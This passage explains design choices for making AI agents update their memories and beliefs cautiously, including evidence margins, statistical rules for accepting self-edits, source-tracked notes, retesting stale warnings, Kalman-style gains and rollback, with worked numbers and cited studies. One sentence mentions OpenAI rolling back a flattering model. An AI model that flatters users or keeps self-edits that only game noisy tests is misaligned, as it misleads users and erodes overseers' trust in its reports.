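Some errors can't be detected from the data alone. If a speed test favours a new version over the old one two thirds of the time, the new version may be faster, or it may be slower and the test results may be reversed. More results from the same test can't show which is true. The agent needs some cases where it can check the answer another way. Until it has them, its conclusion depends on how much it trusted the test to begin with.

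### Which argument applies to real agents?

The exploitation argument applies most directly to agents that buy, negotiate or sign contracts, because other parties choose the offers they see. Some language models overreact, as Gemma did to contrary advice, so a designer who can't measure a model's updates precisely has reason to aim slightly low. But the other party often knows what the agent has read, and may have written it. An agent that fixes a software build usually faces no such opponent. Whether overreaction or underreaction does more harm for that agent depends on the decision, and ignoring a warning can be the worse mistake.

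Nearly every agent misjudges the strength of its evidence somewhat, so misspecification is the more widely applicable argument. But it supports a discount only when the likely errors exaggerate the evidence, as when an agent counts copies as independent reports or trusts a poor source. When the agent can record where a report came from and check the source's past accuracy, modelling copying and reliability explicitly is better than applying a discount. A discount makes most sense for the first few reports from an unfamiliar source, when the agent has no record to go on.

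## Which design choices make an agent update more cautiously, and what do they cost?

The simplest way to make an agent cautious is to shrink every update, but that slows correct updates as much as wrong ones. Many designs instead control when the agent stores a lesson and how it can later discover that the lesson is wrong, without changing the size of the update.

### Waiting for a margin of evidence

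Suppose an agent gets independent signals that are each right 70% of the time, and starts with even odds on whether a rule is true. It stores the rule once confirmations outnumber contradictions by a margin *m*, and rejects it once contradictions lead by *m*. A lead of *m* means odds of (7/3)^*m*, so the chance that the verdict is wrong is

error = 1 / (1 + (7/3)^*m*)

Each signal moves the lead an average of 0.4 in the right direction, so the average wait is *m* × (1 − 2 × error) / 0.4 signals.

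The last two columns of the table cover the case where the world can change. After each verdict, the agent resets its count to zero, and it reverses the verdict if contradictions then outnumber confirmations by *m*.

| Margin | Wrong verdicts | Signals before a verdict | Signals to reverse a verdict that has just become false | Signals between mistaken reversals of a true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
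| 1 | 30% | 1 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 15.5% | 3.4 | 4.1 | 22 |
| 3 | 7.3% | 6.4 | 6.9 | 88 |
| 5 | 1.4% | 12.1 | 12.3 | 850 |

Errors fall roughly exponentially as the margin rises, while the wait grows roughly in proportion to it, so a larger margin is worth the longer wait. The agent doesn't have to underweight any evidence to use one. At a lead of three, its belief is 92.7%, exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. The margin only determines when the agent stores the belief as a rule. Until then, the agent can act on its current best guess, provided that it keeps collecting signals.

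Correlated signals remove much of the accuracy gained by requiring a larger margin. If every result reaches the agent as three copies, one real result is enough to meet a margin of 3, and the agent is wrong 30% of the time. With a margin of 5, it is wrong 15.5% of the time instead of 1.4%. If all the signals come from one faulty test, increasing the margin doesn't help.

Restarting the count matters under drift because, with a full tally, new evidence must first outweigh the lead built up from old evidence before the agent changes its conclusion, as in the speed tests after a new release.

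*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two such memories in simulated trading. One stored a rule after a single episode, and the other activated a rule only after several episodes supported it. When the market relation changed, the single-episode memory improved by 0.72 after two new episodes, relative to an agent that stored nothing, while the stricter memory got worse by 0.18. This is consistent with the delay a threshold should cause, but none of the differences in rule revision was statistically significant. On unseen tasks of a familiar kind, the single-episode memory did worse than storing nothing (−0.46), and the stricter one did about the same (−0.04).

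Some safeguards compare a proposed change to an agent's written skills with the current version before saving it. In testing, harmful updates fell from 12.4% to 6.2% with these safeguards, but missed improvements rose from none to 16.5%. The safeguards were no better at predicting which changes would help on new tasks, and they made the agent more stable mainly by accepting fewer changes.

### Thresholds for changes to the agent itself

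An agent that edits its own prompt faces the same problem, because it judges each edit by noisy test results. A common rule is to keep any edit that scores higher on a small set of test problems. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces this rule with a running bet. It runs the old and new prompts on the same problems and ignores ties. A score starts at 1, rises by half each time only the new prompt succeeds, and halves each time only the old one does. The agent adopts the edit when the score reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the edit is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in twenty, however often the agent checks the score.

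In tests with small Qwen2.5 models where no real improvement was available, the greedy rule adopted 13 to 21 edits per run on arithmetic problems, and 72% to 100% of those edits brought no gain. The weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. PACE adopted fewer than one edit per run. When one large improvement was available, PACE found it and needed about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy rule because it could stop early. When the available improvement was smaller, at 18 points, PACE gained only 14 of them.

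A threshold can also be so strict that the agent never improves. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared five rules over 30 rounds of self-editing, on three benchmarks with two models. The averages across the six combinations are:

| Rule for accepting an edit | Accepted edits that brought no gain | Real improvements accepted | Final gain, in points |
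|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 51% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8% | 22.4 |
| TRUST, their own method | 2.8% | 14% | 24.8 |
| Strict limit on any error, first version | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Strict limit on any error, second version | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |

TRUST limits the expected share of bad edits among those it accepts, rather than the chance of accepting any bad edit. It also allows a small loss, and its threshold loosens as it accepts more edits. With the settings in this experiment, the guarantee is weak, since up to 30% of accepted edits can be worse by 10 points or more.

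The greedy rule did surprisingly well in the end, although almost half of the edits it kept were useless or harmful, because it also found many real improvements that outweighed the damage. TRUST's clearer benefit was stability. The largest drop in performance during a run averaged 5.0 points with the greedy rule and 0.05 with TRUST. Stability matters most for an agent that people are already using.

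### Notes that carry their evidence

A threshold requires a count, so an agent's notes have to record one. A useful note reads "faster in 5 of 7 tests on version 3.1, run in March, results in this file" instead of "the new version is faster". In a later session, the agent can then continue the count, notice that two notes came from the same tests, or recheck the results.

Some existing systems label how well each record or rule is supported. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) requires every record to state one claim, where it applies, and a confidence of high, medium or low. It also tells the agent to narrow, correct or delete a record that new evidence contradicts, and warns that success at a task doesn't confirm every assumption made along the way. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) gives rules evidence levels. A rule moves up a level when its value for predicting task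 success passes one threshold, and down when it falls below another. These labels are easy to read, but an agent can't work out from "medium" how much one more result should change its confidence.

Keeping the source matters more than having a good model write the note. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested whether an agent could recover from notes that had dropped the evidence behind a conclusion. With a stronger model writing the summaries, the recovery score rose from 0.38 to 0.88 on arithmetic problems. But in a memory that extracts separate facts, the stronger model lowered the score from 0.25 to 0.12 and invented more numbers, 32 per memory instead of 26. Only keeping the source and checking against it worked in every design. (The comparison used 24 cases.)

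Updating more cautiously can take extra text and extra work. Chu (2026), in *When Evidence Changes*, gave two 7-billion-parameter models short hospital records, then withdrew or replaced a document. A memory that tracked which document each note came from could repair only the affected notes, using 5 to 10 times fewer tokens than rebuilding everything. Over the whole task, however, it used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as re-reading the current records. When the records grew to about 10,000 tokens, memory used fewer tokens overall than full re-reading after 2 to 14 uses, partly because the extraction step cut text off. Re-reading only the relevant documents used the fewest tokens at every length. An agent that can look a fact up again using few tokens may therefore be better off not storing it, much as some agents write guidance for one task and then discard it.

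### Retesting and expiry

A link to the evidence helps only if the agent follows it. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models six notes and let them check the sources of two. One note said that a discount had hurt customer retention and that the company must not use it again, but a newer record had withdrawn this warning. The models checked that note's source about 20% of the time, compared with 67% when the note contained no warning. As a result, 77% of decisions followed the outdated warning.

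The models could use the correction once they saw it. When Nakayashiki used one of the same two checks on the critical note, decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. That required knowing in advance which note was outdated, but a simple instruction worked almost as well. Telling the models to favor checking notes that limit an action they are considering raised the share of correct decisions by 89 percentage points in a store with three such notes. Showing the date of the latest source record next to each note didn't noticeably change which notes they checked.

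The hot stove effect makes warnings the notes that ordinary experience is least likely to correct, so a retesting schedule should check them first.

Expiry is a cruder version of retesting: the agent deletes a note after a fixed time and has to learn it again. The best lifetime balances relearning against relying on outdated notes. If relearning costs *C* sessions' worth of work, a rule becomes false with a small probability *h* per session, and each session with a false rule costs one session's worth, the average cost per session of a lifetime *L* is roughly

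*C* / *L* + *h* × *L* / 2

The best lifetime for a note is *L* = √(2*C* / *h*). A margin of 3 requires 6.4 tests, so with one change per thousand sessions, notes should last about 110 sessions. If changes are a hundred times rarer, notes should last ten times as long. But few designers know *h*, and a single lifetime for all notes would discard stable facts along with volatile ones. Deletion also loses lessons that were hard to find, such as the rock trick on the simulated island. Marking an old note as unconfirmed and retesting it before use avoids that loss.

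### Training the writer of the memory

Some agents keep one running summary and rewrite it after every step, so each summary depends on the last. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose summary said that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The agent repeatedly saw that the pot was empty, but the claim stayed in the summary through several rewrites, including one in which the agent corrected its location.

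They trained the model that writes the summary to be less sensitive to errors in the previous one. During training, they altered the old summary, kept everything else the same, and measured how much the model's internal representation of the new summary changed:

sensitivity = change in the new representation / change in the old summary's representation

The training penalises any sensitivity above 1. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the success rate on unfamiliar household tasks rose from 92.5% to 94.8%, or three more of the 134 tasks, and the score on science tasks rose from 45.2 to 48.6. In a second model, success on unfamiliar household tasks didn't change. Training the writer to retain information that predicts reward did better in all of these comparisons. Combining all four of the study's training goals did worse than using either the penalty or the retention goal alone.

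It is still unknown whether this training makes errors fade sooner, because Choi and colleagues measured task scores and examined errors in only one run of an agent without the training. The penalty allows a sensitivity of exactly 1, at which an error would carry over to the next rewrite at full strength. At 0.9, an error's influence would halve in about seven rewrites, but so would the influence of a true fact the agent can no longer observe.

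The method also differs from the other, more cautious designs because it makes the agent rely less on the old summary and so gives the newest observation more relative weight, much like a low *d* in Grether's formula. This may help the agent correct an inherited mistake, but it could also make the agent more vulnerable to a misleading new result.

### Calculating beliefs outside the model

A designer can let the model judge each piece of evidence and have a program update the probability, as Edwards proposed for people. The program applies the same weight every time and leaves a record of each step. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tested this on 80 forecasting questions. For each batch of search results, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the answer were yes, and separately if it were no. The program then calculated

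new log-odds = old log-odds + *α* × log((yes rating + 0.5) / (no rating + 0.5))

where *α* is a discount like the one in tempered updating. The best version scored 65.7 on an accuracy index, compared with 63.1 for ignoring the search results and 70.4 for a model that updated its own probability along with a written summary of the evidence. The best *α* was 0.35, so even the most extreme pair of ratings could not quite triple the odds. For one version the best *α* was 0, which means that its ratings were worse than useless. These results flatter the external method, because the researchers chose *α* on the same questions.

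The arithmetic was correct, so the error must have come from the ratings. Search results often repeat one another, and a typicality rating is only a proxy for a likelihood. Asking the model directly for the likelihood ratio worked even worse; its answers were inflated and often in the wrong direction.

External calculation suits evidence whose strength someone has measured, such as the speed test. Even there, reasoning models can now do much of this updating themselves, and Filbry and colleagues suggest that separate machinery for it may no longer be necessary. *BED-LLM* (2025) found that the alternative, leaving past answers in the context and asking again, often produced beliefs inconsistent with those answers.

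### Gains that respond to change

A fixed gain is too low just after a change and too high in a long stable period. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity, adjusts the gain by keeping a running estimate of its own error variance *P*. With drift variance *q* and noise variance *r*, each update uses

*g* = (*P* + *q*) / (*P* + *q* + *r*)

new *P* = (1 − *g*) × (*P* + *q*)

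In the build-time example, with *q* = 0.01 and *r* = 1, an agent that starts with no estimate of the build time uses a gain of 1 for the first build, 0.50 for the second and 0.13 for the tenth. The gain settles at 0.095, which is the best fixed gain for this example. *K-Score* (2026) uses the same filter in reinforcement learning to track rewards, which can shift as an agent finds better behaviour.

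Several kinds of memory use this idea. *FILT3R* (2026) applies it to building a three-dimensional model of a scene from a stream of images, so the gain shrinks as consistent views accumulate. In *GAM-RAG* (2026), a search system changes its record of a sentence's usefulness quickly at first, then more slowly once the record is stable. *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026) shows that several existing memory layers inside language models are special cases with a fixed gain. These layers set how strongly to write without tracking the uncertainty of what is already stored.

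However, the standard filter doesn't raise its gain when an observation is far from its estimate. The gain depends on *q*, *r* and the number of observations, so if the build time jumps from 20 minutes to 35, the settled filter still closes only 9.5% of the gap per build. It takes 28 builds to get within a minute of the new build time.

Change-point detection solves this by looking for results too far from the current estimate to be ordinary noise. The filter's predictions are typically off by 1.05 minutes, so an error of 15 minutes is abnormal. If the agent starts afresh whenever an error exceeds three times the typical size, it catches the jump at once and raises a false alarm about once in 370 builds, assuming normally distributed noise. Outliers, such as a build on a busy machine, would cause more false alarms. Waiting for two errors above the threshold in a row, in the same direction,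 delays the response by one build and cuts the false alarms from ordinary noise to about one in 270,000 builds. Neither rule reliably detects a steady trend of 0.1 minutes per build, so the agent still needs its ordinary gain to follow one.

*PreCoMem* (2026) applies a similar idea to an assistant that talks with a user over a long period. The assistant maintains its beliefs when evidence clearly confirms them (56% of updates) and weakens outdated ones when evidence clearly contradicts them (16%). It puts ambiguous signs of change (27%) in a "waiting room" as tentative hypotheses until more evidence arrives. When the researchers kept those proportions but assigned the treatments at random, performance fell by more than 11 points. The benefit therefore came from matching the treatment to the evidence, and a general instruction to update less often wouldn't have produced it.

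### Undoing a wrong update

All these designs try to make each update better. A designer can also make updates easier to reverse, which limits the harm from mistakes without delaying correct updates.

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a copy of an agent's whole memory after every change, so the user can ask in ordinary language to go back to an earlier state. With Llama 3.1 8B, an agent whose memory was restored, which removed the text about later events, scored 36% on questions about the earlier state. An agent that kept its full memory and was only told to ignore later events scored 2%.

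Finding the right version was much harder. The system chose exactly the right version for 21% of requests on one benchmark and 33% on another. A user who knows the version number can still restore it reliably. But restoring a version discards everything the agent learned afterwards, and it can't undo an email the agent has sent or a file the agent has deleted elsewhere.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) tests a more selective method, in which the agent records which notes led to which claims, plans and actions. When a note is faulty, the agent removes the conclusions that depended on it, keeps those with independent support, and repeats only the affected steps. This gave the highest immediate recovery of the methods tested, but errors came back more often than after a broader recalculation, especially when the fault was an outdated fact. The method also requires someone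 to identify the faulty note first.

Reversing an update and waiting for more evidence protect against different losses. Suppose an agent faces 100 tasks and gets one signal per task that is right 70% of the time. A right rule gains 1 per task, a wrong one loses 1, and having no rule gains nothing. In some versions, 20 tasks after the agent stores a rule, a perfect check replaces the rule if it is wrong. The second column adds an irreversible loss of 50 the first time the agent applies a wrong rule.

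| How the agent stores a rule | Average total, all losses reversible | Average total, with an irreversible loss |
|---|---|---|
| After one signal, no later check | 40 | 25 |
| After one signal, with a later check | 87 | 72 |
| At a margin of 3, no later check | 80 | 76 |
| At a margin of 3, with a later check | 91 | 87 |

Storing early and checking later beats waiting without a check when all losses are reversible. Waiting is slightly better when the first mistake does permanent damage, because no later check can recover the 50 lost. In both cases, it is best to wait and also check later, if the check uses few resources.

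In online fine-tuning, a larger β and tests before release also make each update more cautious. Restoring the old weights, as OpenAI did with its flattering model, reverses an update but can't undo what users have already done on the model's advice.

### How the mechanisms compare

The entry on memory-writer training describes what its method should do, since no experiment has yet measured its effect on lasting errors.

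| Mechanism | Error it prevents | Delay or cost it adds | Behaviour under drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence threshold | Rules that rest on a few lucky results | 6.4 signals at a margin of 3, instead of 1 | Slow with a full tally, about 7 signals if the count restarts |
| Notes with source and count | One result passing as proof, and copies passing as new evidence | More text to store and read, but no delay | Good only if the agent checks the source |
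| Retesting and expiry | Warnings that stop the agent from gathering contrary evidence | Repeated tests and some relearning | Finds a change by the next test or expiry date |
| Less sensitive memory writer | Errors passed from one summary to the next | Extra training, and possibly lost facts | Old facts fade, whether or not they are still true |
| External calculation | Arithmetic mistakes and inconsistent weights | Extra model calls, and slower learning if the weight is low | Poor unless the formula allows for change |
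| Adaptive gain with change detection | Overreaction to noise in stable periods | None, or one observation if it waits for a second surprise | Fast after a jump, but outliers can cause false alarms |
| Versions and rollback | Continuing harm from a wrong update that someone has noticed | Storage, and the loss of later lessons | Can bring back facts that are out of date |
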